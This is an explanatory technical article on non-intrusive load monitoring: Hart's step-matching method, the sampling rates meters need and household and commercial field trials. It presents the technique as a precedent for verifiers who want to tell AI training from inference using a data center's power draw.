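# Non-intrusive load monitoring as a precedent for identifying AI workloads from power use

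## The problem of reading many loads from one meter

Non-intrusive load monitoring (NILM) means working out which appliances are running in a building, and how much power each one uses, from a single meter on the whole supply. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it in the early 1980s for electric utilities, which wanted to know how households used electricity without wiring a sensor to every appliance. AI governance researchers now want to know whether an outsider can similarly tell from a data center's power draw alone that it is training an AI model.

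George Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* explains the household method with a two-hour recording of the total power entering a single-family home. The power rises and falls in sudden steps of two sizes. One size comes from a refrigerator, which switches on and off three times, and the other from a heater, which does so six times. An analyst wants to determine from this recording alone which appliances were on, when, and how much energy each used.

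The aggregate signal is the total power or current recorded at one meter, which is the sum of all the loads behind it plus noise. A load is anything that draws power, and an event is a change in the aggregate signal that a load causes by switching on, off or between states. Analysts tell loads apart by their load signatures, which are measurable features such as the size of the step that a load causes in the aggregate signal. Hart gives the example of a refrigerator that draws 250 watts along with 200 volt-amperes of reactive power, which is power that a motor takes from the supply and returns in every cycle. If both measurements rise by those amounts, the refrigerator has switched on.

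### One equation, many unknowns

At any time t the aggregate signal is a sum:

x(t) = y₁(t) + y₂(t) + … + y_M(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the meter reading, yᵢ(t) is the power of load i, M is the number of loads and e(t) is noise. *Deep Learning Innovations for Energy Efficiency* (2025) treats the task in this form, as an inverse problem in which the analyst has to estimate each yᵢ from x. Splitting x into estimates of each load's power over time is called disaggregation.

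The noise term includes electrical interference, the meter's own error and every load that the analyst has left out of the model. This background differs from home to home, and Liu and Fan (2026) observe in *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency* that a model's estimates can come to depend on the background in the homes that supplied its training data. Models that learn from examples commonly lose accuracy in houses that supplied no data. Training and checking a model both need ground truth, meaning separate measurements of each load, which require the sensors that NILM is meant to avoid.

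At any single instant, the equation has no unique solution, because it has one known total and M unknowns. The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of appliances. Hart (1984), in the early progress report *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method*, calculates that a house with sixteen appliances, each either on or off, can be in 65,536 states, with more than a million possible transitions between them. Many of those states draw nearly the same total power.

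The problem is tractable because two appliances seldom switch at the same moment. Subtracting one steady reading from the next cancels the loads that did not change and usually leaves the step of a single load. This works only if loads add. Hart's condition is that a refrigerator that adds 375 watts when it starts should do so whatever else in the house is running. Steady power draw meets this condition quite well, but the brief surges that appliances draw as they start generally do not.

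### Detecting, naming and measuring

People who discuss NILM often conflate three tasks: detecting changes in load, naming the appliance responsible, and calculating its energy use. *Non-intrusive appliance monitor apparatus*, the patent on the method by Hart, Kern and Schweppe, gives an example that separates them. A house's total power goes from 1,000 watts to 1,500, then to 1,700, down to 1,200, and back to 1,000. Detection finds the four changes and when they occurred. Naming identifies the 200-watt load as the refrigerator because only that load draws reactive power. The energy calculation pairs each rise with the later fall of the same size and multiplies the power by the time between them, so a 500-watt appliance that runs for a quarter of an hour uses 125 watt-hours.

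A monitor can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. It may measure a 500-watt heater accurately for months without identifying whether it is a toaster oven or a water bed. It may also name an appliance correctly but get its energy use badly wrong because it missed a single event. *Non-Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring* (Norford and colleagues, 1992) describes a field test in which the software missed a clothes dryer switching off one day and switching on the next, and so recorded the dryer as running from late one evening until the middle of the following day.

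Naming is the hardest of the three. Hart's 1984 report divides it into two problems: learning from the signal what distinct appliances a house contains, and then attaching common names such as "refrigerator" to them. Hart judged the first "by far the most difficult" part of the whole project and expected that software would never fully automate the second. Tracking appliances whose signatures someone had already supplied was much easier. A simple program that held the signatures of seventeen appliances, and could not learn new ones, correctly recognized over 90% of the changes above 200 watts in an entire house over periods of several days.

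The gap exists because the signal contains the size and time of each step but no labels. Linking a 300-watt step to a refrigerator requires outside knowledge of what refrigerators are usually like, and that knowledge is imprecise. Hart proposed describing refrigerators as a class by a draw of 100 to 500 watts, a motor's reactive power, and a cycle of between ten minutes and an hour, but plenty of other appliances fall within some of those limits. Manufacturers also keep bringing out new models, so the list of known appliances is never finished. When Norford and colleagues reported in 1992 on their 1987–88 field test, analysts were still applying the naming rules by hand. In the patent, if the software could not settle on one class, it would print the load's properties and leave the naming to a human expert.

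### Four kinds of load

How well an analyst can pick out a load from the meter's total depends on how that load behaves when it is running. The simplest loads, such as toasters and ordinary light bulbs, are either on or off, so each causes one step up in the total when it turns on and a matching step down when it turns off.

A multi-state load has several distinct power levels. Washing machines and dishwashers are examples, since they fill, rinse, spin and pump at different powers. Hart's main example is a lamp with a three-way bulb of 100, 150 and 250 watts. Turning the switch through its positions adds 100 watts, then 50, then 100, and then removes 250. The 50-watt step occurs because a 100-watt filament goes off as a 150-watt filament comes on, and the meter registers only the difference. An analyst who looked only for pairs of equal on and off steps could not identify this lamp. A refrigerator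 is also a multi-state load if it defrosts itself and has a light inside. Hart measured six states in one such refrigerator.

Continuously variable loads, such as dimmed lights and variable-speed hand tools, can draw any level of power within a range. They may drift between levels without a clean step, so the method has few distinct changes to detect.

The last kind is always on. A wired smoke alarm or an internet router draws the same power day and night, so it produces no events and blends into the signal's baseline. In the patent's example, the four steps cancel out and give no information about the 1,000 watts underneath them.

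Hart conceded in his 1989 article *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* that the method could not follow loads that vary continuously, never switch, or are very small, but he thought this mattered little for the utilities' purposes. That was a fair judgment for houses, where the appliances that use the most energy mostly switch on and off in large steps. It applies less well to commercial buildings, where Norford and colleagues found that even fixed-speed motors draw varying power because the work they do varies, and that electrical noise could confuse the detector built for homes.

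### What the utilities wanted

Researchers at MIT developed the idea between about 1983 and 1985. The earliest items in Hart's bibliography, *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitor Published References*, are D. Brown's bachelor's thesis on identifying appliances, from January 1983, and Ed Kern's talk "Appliance Signatures", from that June. Hart's progress report followed in September 1984, and a report on a prototype a year later. Hart, Kern and Fred Schweppe are the inventors on the patent, which they assigned to MIT and the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, which had paid for the work from the start.

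The utilities wanted appliance statistics for two purposes. They had to forecast demand, from hours to decades ahead, to have enough power stations and lines, and they wanted to measure the effect of special tariffs, such as the discounts many of them offered on electric water heating. Public utility commissions also required appliance data to judge efficiency standards and rebates. Laboratory tests could not supply this data, because a refrigerator in a kitchen where people keep opening the door uses a different amount of energy from the same refrigerator on a test bench.

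The existing way to get such data was to put a sensor on each appliance in dozens or hundreds of homes. Hart's 1989 article lists its drawbacks. Installation was slow and expensive and could damage the house, and technicians had to return whenever the residents bought a new appliance. Only some people would agree to it, and they tended to care about energy already, which skewed the sample. Seeing the equipment might also change their habits. A box that plugs in at the electricity meter avoids nearly all of these problems, which is why it is called "non-intrusive".

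The same property worried Hart, because the box could also hang on a utility pole, where residents would never notice it. From the traces of test homes, Hart could tell that one resident took showers at noon. In another house, Hart could tell when someone had made the bed, because it was a heated water bed whose heater ran for shorter spells with the blankets on. Hart expected that governments had long used something similar on foreign embassies, but admitted having no evidence. Hart also anticipated that people who objected to monitoring would try to mask their power use, and that the masking might itself give them away.

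### The same question at a data center

The main loads in an AI data center are alike, unlike those in a house. They are accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once and so suit AI work far better than ordinary processors. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU); Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs draw about 130 megawatts. That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power.

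Accelerators do two kinds of AI work, training and inference, that rules might treat differently. A model consists largely of parameters. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the USCC, a US government commission on China, prepared for Congress, defines parameters as the learned numerical values that determine how the model handles inputs and produces outputs. Training sets those values in repeated steps, usually synchronized across many chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each step into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. In the optimizer update, they make those changes. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests and needs only the forward pass. Fine-tuning,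 which adapts an existing model to a particular use, also changes parameters and is in that sense a smaller kind of training.

The household comparison fits AI workloads less well. In a house, the appliance and the activity are nearly the same thing, so an analyst who has found the toaster knows that someone is making toast. But the same GPU may train a model in the morning and serve one in the afternoon. The analyst therefore has to infer what identical chips are doing from how power use changes over time, for instance from the rhythm of synchronized training steps.

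The reason for wanting the name is mostly political. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point to a proposed international agreement that would monitor, restrict or ban training above certain amounts of computing while allowing inference. Nobody could enforce such a rule without telling the two apart. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same. They describe six ways to check:

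- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Much of the case for a power meter is that the verifier has to trust the operator less. Chips already report their own power use, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that software under the operator's control reads those counters, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) extends the objection to network taps and interviews, which depend on the operator's hardware or staff. A meter clamped around an incoming cable depends on neither, provided that the verifier can protect it from tampering, and it can be installed in an existing data center. It also reveals far less than the other sources would. The verifier may end up with little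 more than a power reading because it is the one measurement that both sides will accept.

Such a verifier can use power measurements in several ways. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include power monitoring as a means of finding hidden sites. A large load is a reason to look at a building, but other facilities, such as smelters, also draw large loads. Baker and colleagues would use the meter to check that the jobs an operator has declared add up to the computing that the site's power implies. The most demanding use, and the closest to NILM, is to infer the kind of work from the power signal itself.

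Kimpson and colleagues use what is in effect the household equation. The power behind the meter is the sum of a fixed overhead, one dominant job, and a background of smaller training and fine-tuning runs, and the meter adds noise. In their simulations the dominant job takes 90% of the peak power that the AI work can draw. The verifier only has to decide whether the dominant job is training or the inference that the operator declared, so it does not need to recover every term.

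Identifying an AI workload from power use is a narrower task than naming every appliance in a kitchen, and in that respect easier, but errors matter more. A utility averaged its results over many homes, so misreading an occasional dryer did little harm. A verifier has to reach a finding about one site, whose operator may have reasons to mislead. The verifier may also lack detailed measurements. Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic meter to take about ten readings a second at a rack of servers or the building's main supply, rather than at individual chips.

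## Choosing what to measure and how often

Most modern electricity meters measure voltage and current many times a second, calculate a few summary figures, and save or send those figures much less often. *The Price of Undersampling Nonintrusive Electrical Data* (Martínez, Langham and colleagues, 2026) points out that household smart meters work this way, and that most studies have only the infrequent summary figures to work with. Anyone who sets up a monitor has to decide in advance which figures to keep and how often to record them, because later analysis can't recover what the meter discarded.

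### What each measurement adds

Real power is the rate at which a load uses energy, and it is what household bills charge for. A meter calculates it by multiplying voltage by current at each instant and averaging over one cycle of the mains supply, which lasts a fiftieth of a second in Europe and a sixtieth in North America:

P = (1/N) Σ v[n] · i[n]

Here v[n] and i[n] are the nth of N voltage and current samples in the cycle. According to the survey *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Approaches for Disaggregated Energy Sensing*, real power can by itself identify large loads with a distinctive draw, such as electric heaters and water pumps. Real power alone cannot separate two appliances that draw about the same power.

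Reactive power separates some of those pairs. A small heater might use 250 watts, the same as Hart's refrigerator. The heater's current rises and falls exactly in step with the voltage, so energy flows only one way. The refrigerator's motor stores some energy in a magnetic field and returns it in every cycle, so its current lags behind the voltage. Real power is V·I·cos φ and reactive power is V·I·sin φ, where V and I are the effective voltage and current and φ is the lag. The heater has no lag and so no reactive power. The refrigerator's 200 volt-amperes of reactive power correspond to a lag of about a tenth of a cycle. The two appliances are far apart on a chart of real power against reactive power, although many small appliances are still close together near the origin.

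Those formulas assume that the current follows a sine wave, but many modern devices draw it in short bursts. A current that repeats every mains cycle is a sum of sine waves at whole multiples of the mains frequency, and the components above the first are its harmonics. On a 50 Hz supply, the third harmonic is at 150 Hz. The survey contrasts a water boiler, whose current is a sine wave, with an induction cooker, which has clearly visible higher harmonics. Martínez and colleagues store eight numbers per cycle, the real and reactive power at the mains frequency and at its third, fifth and seventh harmonics.

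Start-up transients are the brief surges that loads draw before they settle. Martínez and colleagues compared recordings of one refrigerator in UK-DALE, a public dataset from five British homes. In data with 50 readings a second, the height of the surge varied little between start-ups, with a standard deviation of 29 volt-amperes. In the dataset's six-second readings, the standard deviation was 611 volt-amperes and the refrigerator looked like many different machines, because a reading might fall anywhere on the surge or miss it entirely.

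A voltage-current curve plots current against voltage through one mains cycle. A heater traces a straight line, a motor traces an ellipse, and harmonics add bends and loops. Analysts often turn the curve into a small picture and train image-recognition software to classify it. The picture needs enough detail to show the loops, which in Martínez and colleagues' example are visible in an 80-by-80 grid but not in a 20-by-20 one. The finer grid holds 6,400 values per cycle, ten times as many as in the raw UK-DALE waveforms it would summarize.

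The measurements other than real power mainly reveal what kind of equipment is running. That helps a lot in a kitchen, but in a hall of identical accelerators, the meter's sampling rate matters more.

### How slow readings distort fast patterns

A heating element might draw 1,000 watts for five seconds, switch off for five, and repeat. If a meter reports the element's average power once a minute, every reading is 500 watts, because each minute contains exactly six cycles. The element then looks like a steady load of half the size. If the meter instead reports the power at a single instant each minute, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle, so the readings are all 1,000 watts or all zero, depending on when the meter started.

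Real cycles rarely fit exactly into a minute. If the cycle lasts 9.6 seconds, half on and half off, a minute holds 6.25 cycles, and each instantaneous reading falls a quarter of a cycle later than the last. The readings run 1,000, 1,000, 0, 0 and then repeat, so the element seems to switch on for two minutes and off for two, 25 times slower than its real cycle. Engineers call this aliasing. The false frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest whole multiple of the reading rate, here 6.25 minus 6, or 0.25 cycles a minute. Averaging weakens the effect without removing it. Averaged readings would run 520, 520, 480, 480, which still shows a faint, false four-minute cycle.

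To avoid aliasing, a meter has to take more than two readings per cycle of the fastest component in the signal. Loads that switch sharply produce components much faster than their basic cycle. Martínez and colleagues found aliasing in UK-DALE's six-second readings of a soldering iron, which show a strong but false cycle of about 50 seconds. The iron actually cycles roughly every five seconds. The same false cycle appeared when the researchers thinned their faster data to one value every six seconds. They calculate that measuring this iron requires at least 0.8 readings a second.

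A washing machine in the same house shows that meeting the minimum sampling rate for the basic rhythm may not be enough. Its drum motor repeated a pattern every 25 seconds, so readings every six seconds gave about four per repetition. The rhythm was still missing from the six-second data, in which the short pulses had blended into a jagged line.

The same limits apply to measuring how often AI training steps repeat. Ten readings a second could in principle capture a rhythm of just under five steps a second, but a half-hourly billing meter would average it away.

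### What survives at each rate

The table gives typical sampling rates, from billing meters to laboratory equipment. The daily counts assume one stored value per reading in the first three rows and a 50 Hz supply in the fourth.

| What the meter stores | Numbers a day | What the record still shows | Loads an analyst can hope to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading every 30 minutes | 48 | Long blocks of heavy use | Electric vehicle charging, electric heating, tank water heaters |
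| One reading a minute | 1,440 | Steps that last several minutes | Those loads, and some shorter uses such as kettles |
| One reading every 6 seconds | 14,400 | Most power steps, but few surges | Most large appliances |
| Eight values per mains cycle | 35 million | Surges, reactive power, low harmonics | Motors, heaters and electronics of similar wattage |
| Voltage and current at 16 kHz | 2.8 billion | The shape of each wave | Perhaps 20 to 40 appliances |

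Half-hourly data costs almost nothing extra where utilities have already installed smart meters, but researchers disagree about what it can show. *BMI* (2020), a paper on detecting fuel poverty, concludes that it reveals whether anyone is home but gives no reliable information about appliances. Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, had more success because they chose an easier task, detecting whether a household owned a given appliance rather than when it ran. With up to a year of readings per home, their best classifier scored 0.84 out of 1 for electric water heaters in one French dataset, but only 0.64 on Irish homes, where some water heaters work on demand and draw short spikes.

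Half-hourly meter readings reveal little about individual appliances, so outside information has to fill the gap. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) splits such readings into nine categories with the help of a short household questionnaire. In one Irish home, the results differed from the energy supplier's app estimates by an average of 3.17 percentage points per category. The questionnaire alone differed by 3.34 points, and the meter data alone by 18.08. This is a weak test because it covers one home and relies on an app's estimates, but homes with separately metered appliances gave some support. In the UK-DALE house with the longest record, adding the questionnaire cut the error on four groups of appliances from 9.63 points to 5.37.

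However, a questionnaire records what people own, not how much they use it. In another house, the method estimated that a washing machine used 30.2 kilowatt-hours a month when it actually used 3.4. For a data center, the operator's declaration would have to take the questionnaire's place, but that declaration is what a verifier wants to check.

Readings every 1 to 60 seconds show individual appliances switching on and off. In Britain, an inexpensive add-on to a smart meter supplies readings every ten seconds, which *BMI* considers enough to recognize ovens, kettles and microwaves. One reading a minute can be enough for a large, long-lasting load. *Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring of Electric Vehicle Charging with Low Sampling Rate* (2014) presents an algorithm that accurately estimated car charging at that rate, even while air conditioners were running, and needed no training data.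 *A comparison of non-intrusive load monitoring methods for commercial and residential buildings* (2014) concluded that elevators need faster sampling because they draw power only briefly. The only elevator data its researchers could line up with the building's total came at one-minute intervals.

Kilohertz sampling captures the shape of the waves. *A Step towards Advanced Metering for the Smart Grid* (2016) puts the minimum at 16 samples per mains cycle for basic effective values, 64 for total harmonic distortion and 256 for a full harmonic spectrum. On a 50 Hz supply, 256 samples per cycle is 12,800 samples a second. The paper reports that sampling at 10 to 40 kHz can distinguish 20 to 40 appliances, and sampling above 1 MHz can distinguish 40 to 100. At the highest rates, analysts can tell apart bulbs in different rooms by the electrical noise they put onto the wiring. This noise depends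 on each house's wiring, so a signature learned in one home may not work in another.

Hardware and storage requirements rise quickly with the sampling rate. Standard meters would need new hardware to sample above about 5 kHz, according to the 2012-era survey of load signatures, and instruments for the megahertz range are often custom-built. UK-DALE takes 7.6 terabytes at 16 kHz, even compressed, but 3.5 gigabytes as six-second readings. Martínez and colleagues compromise on eight values per cycle, which needs well under half a terabyte a year. They also suggest saving a slow stream continuously and adding a short burst of fast data whenever a load switches.

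### Changing only the sampling rate

Sampling rates are hard to compare across studies because the homes and methods usually differ too. Petralia and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same classifiers on the same data at several rates. For smaller appliances, they used REFIT, a set of recordings from 20 British homes, and asked whether each appliance had run on a given day. They trained on most of the homes and tested on two others.

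Petralia and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the method detects). They calculated it once for "present" and once for "absent" and averaged the two. Going from one reading a minute to one every 30 minutes lowered the average score by almost 0.1, and that of the best classifier by 0.15. Scores fell most for short-lived loads. On kettles, one classifier scored 0.2 higher with one-minute data than with half-hourly data. The average kettle score with half-hourly data was about 0.45, roughly what a coin toss would achieve. They recommend that utilities record at least every 15 minutes.

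At much higher sampling rates, extra data helps less consistently. In *A study on the impact of data sampling rates*, Huchtkoetter and Reinhardt (2019) took 12 kHz recordings from a house in Pittsburgh and lowered the sampling rate in steps. They ran two detectors on each version to find when appliances switched. One detects jumps in average power, and the other applies a statistical test to neighboring stretches of data.

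On the quieter of the home's two supply circuits, the jump detector's F1 score was 0.64 at 12 kHz, stayed between 0.47 and 0.48 from 3 kHz down to 750 Hz, and fell to 0.23 at 375 Hz. The statistical test's score fell from 0.28 to 0.15 at 800 Hz and almost zero at 375 Hz. On the noisier circuit, neither detector reached 0.1 at any sampling rate. The statistical test did slightly better there after some reduction in the rate, probably because averaging removed noise that had caused false detections.

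Huchtkoetter and Reinhardt conclude that about 1 kHz is enough. That slightly overstates how well the slower data works, since the first reduction in sampling rate lowered the jump detector's score by a quarter. Nor is 1 kHz a general minimum for NILM. Both detectors compared stretches of about a twelfth of a second, and one designed for longer stretches might work with slower readings. Processing time is a stronger reason to reduce the data. At the full rate, the statistical test took almost 24 minutes to process ten minutes of recording on a desktop computer, too slow to keep up with a live meter. At 3 kHz it took six minutes.

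Other work also finds that the benefit of faster sampling depends on the load. *On the relationship between sampling rate and Hidden Markov Models accuracy* reports that accuracy correlated with sampling rate for a family of methods that model appliances as moving between hidden states, and that the appliances fell into two distinct groups. In *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues (2013) derived an upper limit on how well any method can tell two situations apart. The limit depends on noise and device usage as well as sampling rate.

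### Current practice

Most researchers work with data sampled at low rates. *Towards trustworthy Energy Disaggregation* (2022) says commercial meters commonly report between once a second and once every ten seconds, and attributes this to the costs of hardware, transmission and storage. *A Survey of Traditional and Emerging Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) cites an earlier review that lists sampling intervals shorter than ten seconds among the factors that improve neural networks' results. *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (Xiang, Su and Zong, 2026) still lists cost, data quality and the balance between speed and accuracy among the obstacles to practical use.

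*HiFAKES* (2024) notes that public high-frequency datasets typically cover no more than five homes. A model trained on so few homes has little chance to learn how appliances vary. Liu, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in Smart Grids*, found that industrial datasets of any kind are extremely scarce. The widely used household datasets mostly offer either kilohertz waveforms or readings a second or more apart. Kimpson and colleagues expect ten readings a second at a data center, which falls between the two, so there are few household results at the rate a verifier would probably have.

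## Detecting switching events and matching them to appliances

Hart's method works on changes, or steps, in the aggregate signal rather than on its level. *Non-intrusive appliance load monitoring system based on a modern kWh-meter* (Pihala, 1998) explains why it works badly to search instead for the combination of appliances whose known power best fits each meter reading. The analyst never has a complete list of appliances, so the calculation would describe an unknown appliance as a mixture of known ones. A change of a few watts could also shift the best fit to one in which many appliances seem to have switched at once, which hardly ever happens in a real home. When the analyst matches steps, an unknown appliance usually just leaves a step that matches nothing.

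### From meter readings to energy use

The software first corrects for the supply voltage, which can vary by 10% in either direction. A heating element draws current in proportion to voltage, so its power varies with the square of the voltage. In an example in the patent by Hart and colleagues, the line voltage jumps from 110 to 120 volts. That alone would raise a heater's power by 19%, although nobody had touched a switch. The software therefore converts each reading to what the load would draw at a fixed reference voltage:

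P_norm(t) = (V_ref / V(t))² · P(t)

The same formula applies to reactive power. V_ref is 120 volts in the patent and 230 volts in Pihala's Finnish system.

The square is exact only for loads with constant electrical properties. Pihala reproduces Hart's measurements of the best-fitting exponent for each of four appliances. Only the coffee maker had an exponent of 2, because the water keeps its heating element at a steady temperature. The exponent was 1.5 for a light bulb, and for a refrigerator it was 0.7 for real power and 2.9 for reactive power. Pihala used 2 for every appliance, since it was unclear what other values would suit the widest range of appliances.

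Next, the software looks for steady periods. The patent suggests treating the signal as steady when its real power stays within 35 watts and its reactive power within 35 volt-amperes for two seconds. The software skips everything between steady periods, including start-up surges, and subtracts the old steady level from the new one. Pihala's version averages two readings on each side of the change to reduce noise.

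The software then plots each step change in power on a chart of real power against reactive power. An appliance that switches often produces one cluster of points for its rises and a roughly mirrored cluster for its falls. The software attributes these clusters to appliances and treats isolated points as noise, rarely used appliances, or two appliances switching together.

In practice, clusters are fairly wide. Many motors and heating elements draw less power as they run, so the drop when they switch off is smaller than the rise when they switch on. In Hart's home, the voltage correction tightened the refrigerator's cluster only along the reactive power axis. Hart's 1984 report suggests that the remaining scatter in real power came from differences in the compressor's temperature and pressure at start-up.

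Pihala's software draws a rectangle around each cluster, with larger rectangles for larger appliances. If a 2,000-watt appliance and a 60-watt one switch on together, the software records only the larger. Pihala accepted this because the aim was to account for as much energy as possible.

The software pairs each fall in power with a rise by searching backward for one that fits the same appliance. Pihala allows the fall to be up to 10% smaller than the rise. If two appliances fit, the software checks which of the three supply phases carried the step. If both still fit, it first tries the appliance that normally runs for a shorter time.

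A monitoring system must also match each cluster to an appliance. In Pihala's system, someone can go through the house once, switching appliances on and off while the recorder labels each step. The American developers wanted to avoid that visit, so their software compared clusters with a library of signatures. In his 1989 article, Hart notes that an electric stove burner switches fully on and off every few seconds, whereas an oven's thermostat does so over minutes. Timing can therefore distinguish the two even when they draw similar power.

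Finally, the software calculates the energy of each cycle:

E = ½ · (ΔP_on + |ΔP_off|) · (V / V_ref)² · Δt

This averages the rise and the fall, converts the result back to the actual voltage and multiplies it by the running time.

### A ten-minute example

The numbers in this example are invented. A home has a constant background load of 200 watts, and its supply voltage stays at the reference value. A heater, a refrigerator and a kettle each run once.

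| Time (min:s) | Real power step | Reactive power step | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | +1,950 W | 0 | Heater on |
| 2:00 | +150 W | +180 VAR | Refrigerator on |
| 3:00 | +2,000 W | 0 | Kettle on |
| 6:00 | −1,960 W | 0 | Kettle off |
| 8:00 | −130 W | −180 VAR | Refrigerator off |
| 9:00 | −1,900 W | 0 | Heater off |

VAR stands for volt-amperes of reactive power. The refrigerator is easy to pair because nothing else draws reactive power. It averaged 140 watts for six minutes, using 14 watt-hours.

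The heater and the kettle have overlapping clusters. Suppose the software pairs each fall with the earlier rise closest to it in size. Pihala used this rule for lamps and other small appliances, and acknowledged that it might pair events from different appliances. The fall of 1,960 watts at 6:00 is 10 watts from the heater's rise and 40 watts from the kettle's, so the software records the heater as switched off. It then pairs the kettle's rise with the fall at 9:00.

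| Appliance | True running time | True energy | Estimated running time | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 8 min | 257 Wh | 5 min | 163 Wh |
| Kettle | 3 min | 99 Wh | 6 min | 195 Wh |
| Refrigerator | 6 min | 14 Wh | 6 min | 14 Wh |
| Total | | 370 Wh | | 372 Wh |

One wrong match nearly doubled the kettle's estimated energy and cut the heater's by more than a third. The total is only 2 watt-hours too high, so comparing it with the meter's total would not reveal the mistake. Pairing each fall with the most recent rise would have given the right answer here, but not if the heater had switched off first.

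Missing events altogether can do more damage, as happened with the clothes dryer in the 1987–88 field test.

### Appliances with several settings

Pairing each rise with an equal fall does not work for multi-state loads such as the three-way lamp. Hart represented such appliances as finite-state machines, which are diagrams of an appliance's possible states. An arrow marks each possible change of state and is labeled with the step in power that the change causes at the meter. The three-way lamp goes through its states in a fixed order, while a fan with push buttons can jump from any speed to any other.

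Pihala's example is a large water boiler used for heating. The utility switches on 10 kilowatts of its heating capacity in the evening and another 20 two hours later. When the water is hot, a thermostat turns off all 30 at once. To calculate the energy, the software matches 20 kilowatts of that fall with the most recent rise and the remaining 10 with the earlier one. The boiler therefore drew 10 kilowatts for the first two hours and 30 after that.

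Learning these models from the aggregate signal is much harder than using them, because they can fit almost any data. A model with a single state, and an arrow back to that state for every recorded step, fits any house perfectly but gives no information about its appliances. Hart proposed rules to exclude such models. For example, no arrow may return to the state it left, and it must be possible to get from every state to every other. When Hart wrote the 1984 report, no one had proved that any such set of rules would leave only one model for a given house.

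The number of possible changes also grows quickly with the number of states. A blender with seven speeds has eight states, including off, and 56 possible changes between them. Its owner would probably never make them all, so the software would have little data to learn them from.

### Start-up surges in commercial buildings

Total power is noisier in commercial buildings than in homes. In *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Systems*, Sharp measured total power at a home and a 12,000-square-foot office. In the home, one 60-watt lamp was clearly visible above the noise. In the office, the larger central air conditioners were easy to pick out, but noise hid when a small room unit switched off. Office lights were detectable only when people switched groups of them together. One laser printer could draw a burst of about a kilowatt three times a minute, and the building's total commonly fluctuated by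 2 or 3 kilowatts or more.

Leeb and Kirtley (1993), in *A Multiscale Transient Event Detector for Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, point out that commercial and industrial sites deliberately make loads electrically alike. They correct the power factor, which largely cancels reactive power, and balance loads across the supply. Motors and lamps can then appear close together on the chart that Hart's method uses. Loads in these buildings may also switch very frequently, leaving fewer steady periods to compare.

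*Transient Event Detection in Spectral Envelope Estimates for Nonintrusive Load Monitoring* (Leeb, Shaw and Kirtley, 1995) uses the start-up surges that Hart's method discards. The shape of a surge depends on the physical task the load performs. A motor draws a large current until its rotor is up to speed, which took about 0.3 seconds in one recording. A fluorescent lamp has to strike an arc, which produces a different shape. These differences usually remain after power factor correction.

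Their equipment first averages the current over at least one mains cycle in a way that separates real power, reactive power and selected harmonics. This produces smooth curves, called spectral envelopes, that show how each quantity changes during the surge. The detector searches the envelopes for short stretches of sharp change, which Leeb and colleagues call v-sections, instead of trying to match the whole surge. It can therefore recognize two overlapping surges as long as each v-section coincides only with a nearly flat part of the other surge.

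To compare a stored v-section t with an equally long stretch x of new data, the detector subtracts the mean from each and scales the results to unit length:

t′ = (t − mean(t)) / ‖t − mean(t)‖

It does the same to x to get x′. The product t′ · x′ equals 1 if t and x have exactly the same shape, and the detector accepts values close to 1. It also uses a second product, t′ · x, to check the size, so that a small fluctuation of the right shape does not count as a motor. The detector repeats the search at three time scales because a large motor's surge often has the same shape as a small one's but is taller and longer.

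Leeb and colleagues tested the detector on a stand with two kinds of fluorescent lamp banks, a small motor and a five-horsepower motor. They recorded templates for the lamps and the small motor but collected no data from the five-horsepower motor. The detector identified that motor at the coarsest time scale. It also correctly identified three loads whose surges overlapped.

They describe their examples as representative of several hundred experiments but give no error rate. They also show no results for colliding v-sections, which they expected the detector generally could not resolve. Their test stand had four loads, far fewer than Sharp's office contained.

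A surge also gives little indication of when a load stops. Hart noted in 1984 that if two running appliances differ only in their surges, an analyst can tell which started first but not which stopped first. Calculating each appliance's energy use requires both its start and stop times.

### Field trials

The first trial ran for 69 hours in Hart's own home, using the program that held the signatures of seventeen appliances. The program matched 94.5% of the steps above 200 watts to an appliance, but accounted for only 30.5% of the home's energy. Excluding the monitoring equipment, which drew 250 watts throughout, raises that share to 42.8%. Most of the remaining energy went to appliances that were not among the seventeen.

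The appliances had no individual meters in this trial, so the main check was Hart's knowledge of what was running. Some misses had simple causes. For example, Hart had measured the iron while it was cold, so the program twice failed to recognize the smaller drop in power when it switched off hot.

Hart's 1989 article reports trials of a later prototype in three homes, where it detected 75% to 90% of the switching events of the appliances it had identified. It also revealed that one home's underground septic pump had failed, which the owner did not know because the alarm had failed too.

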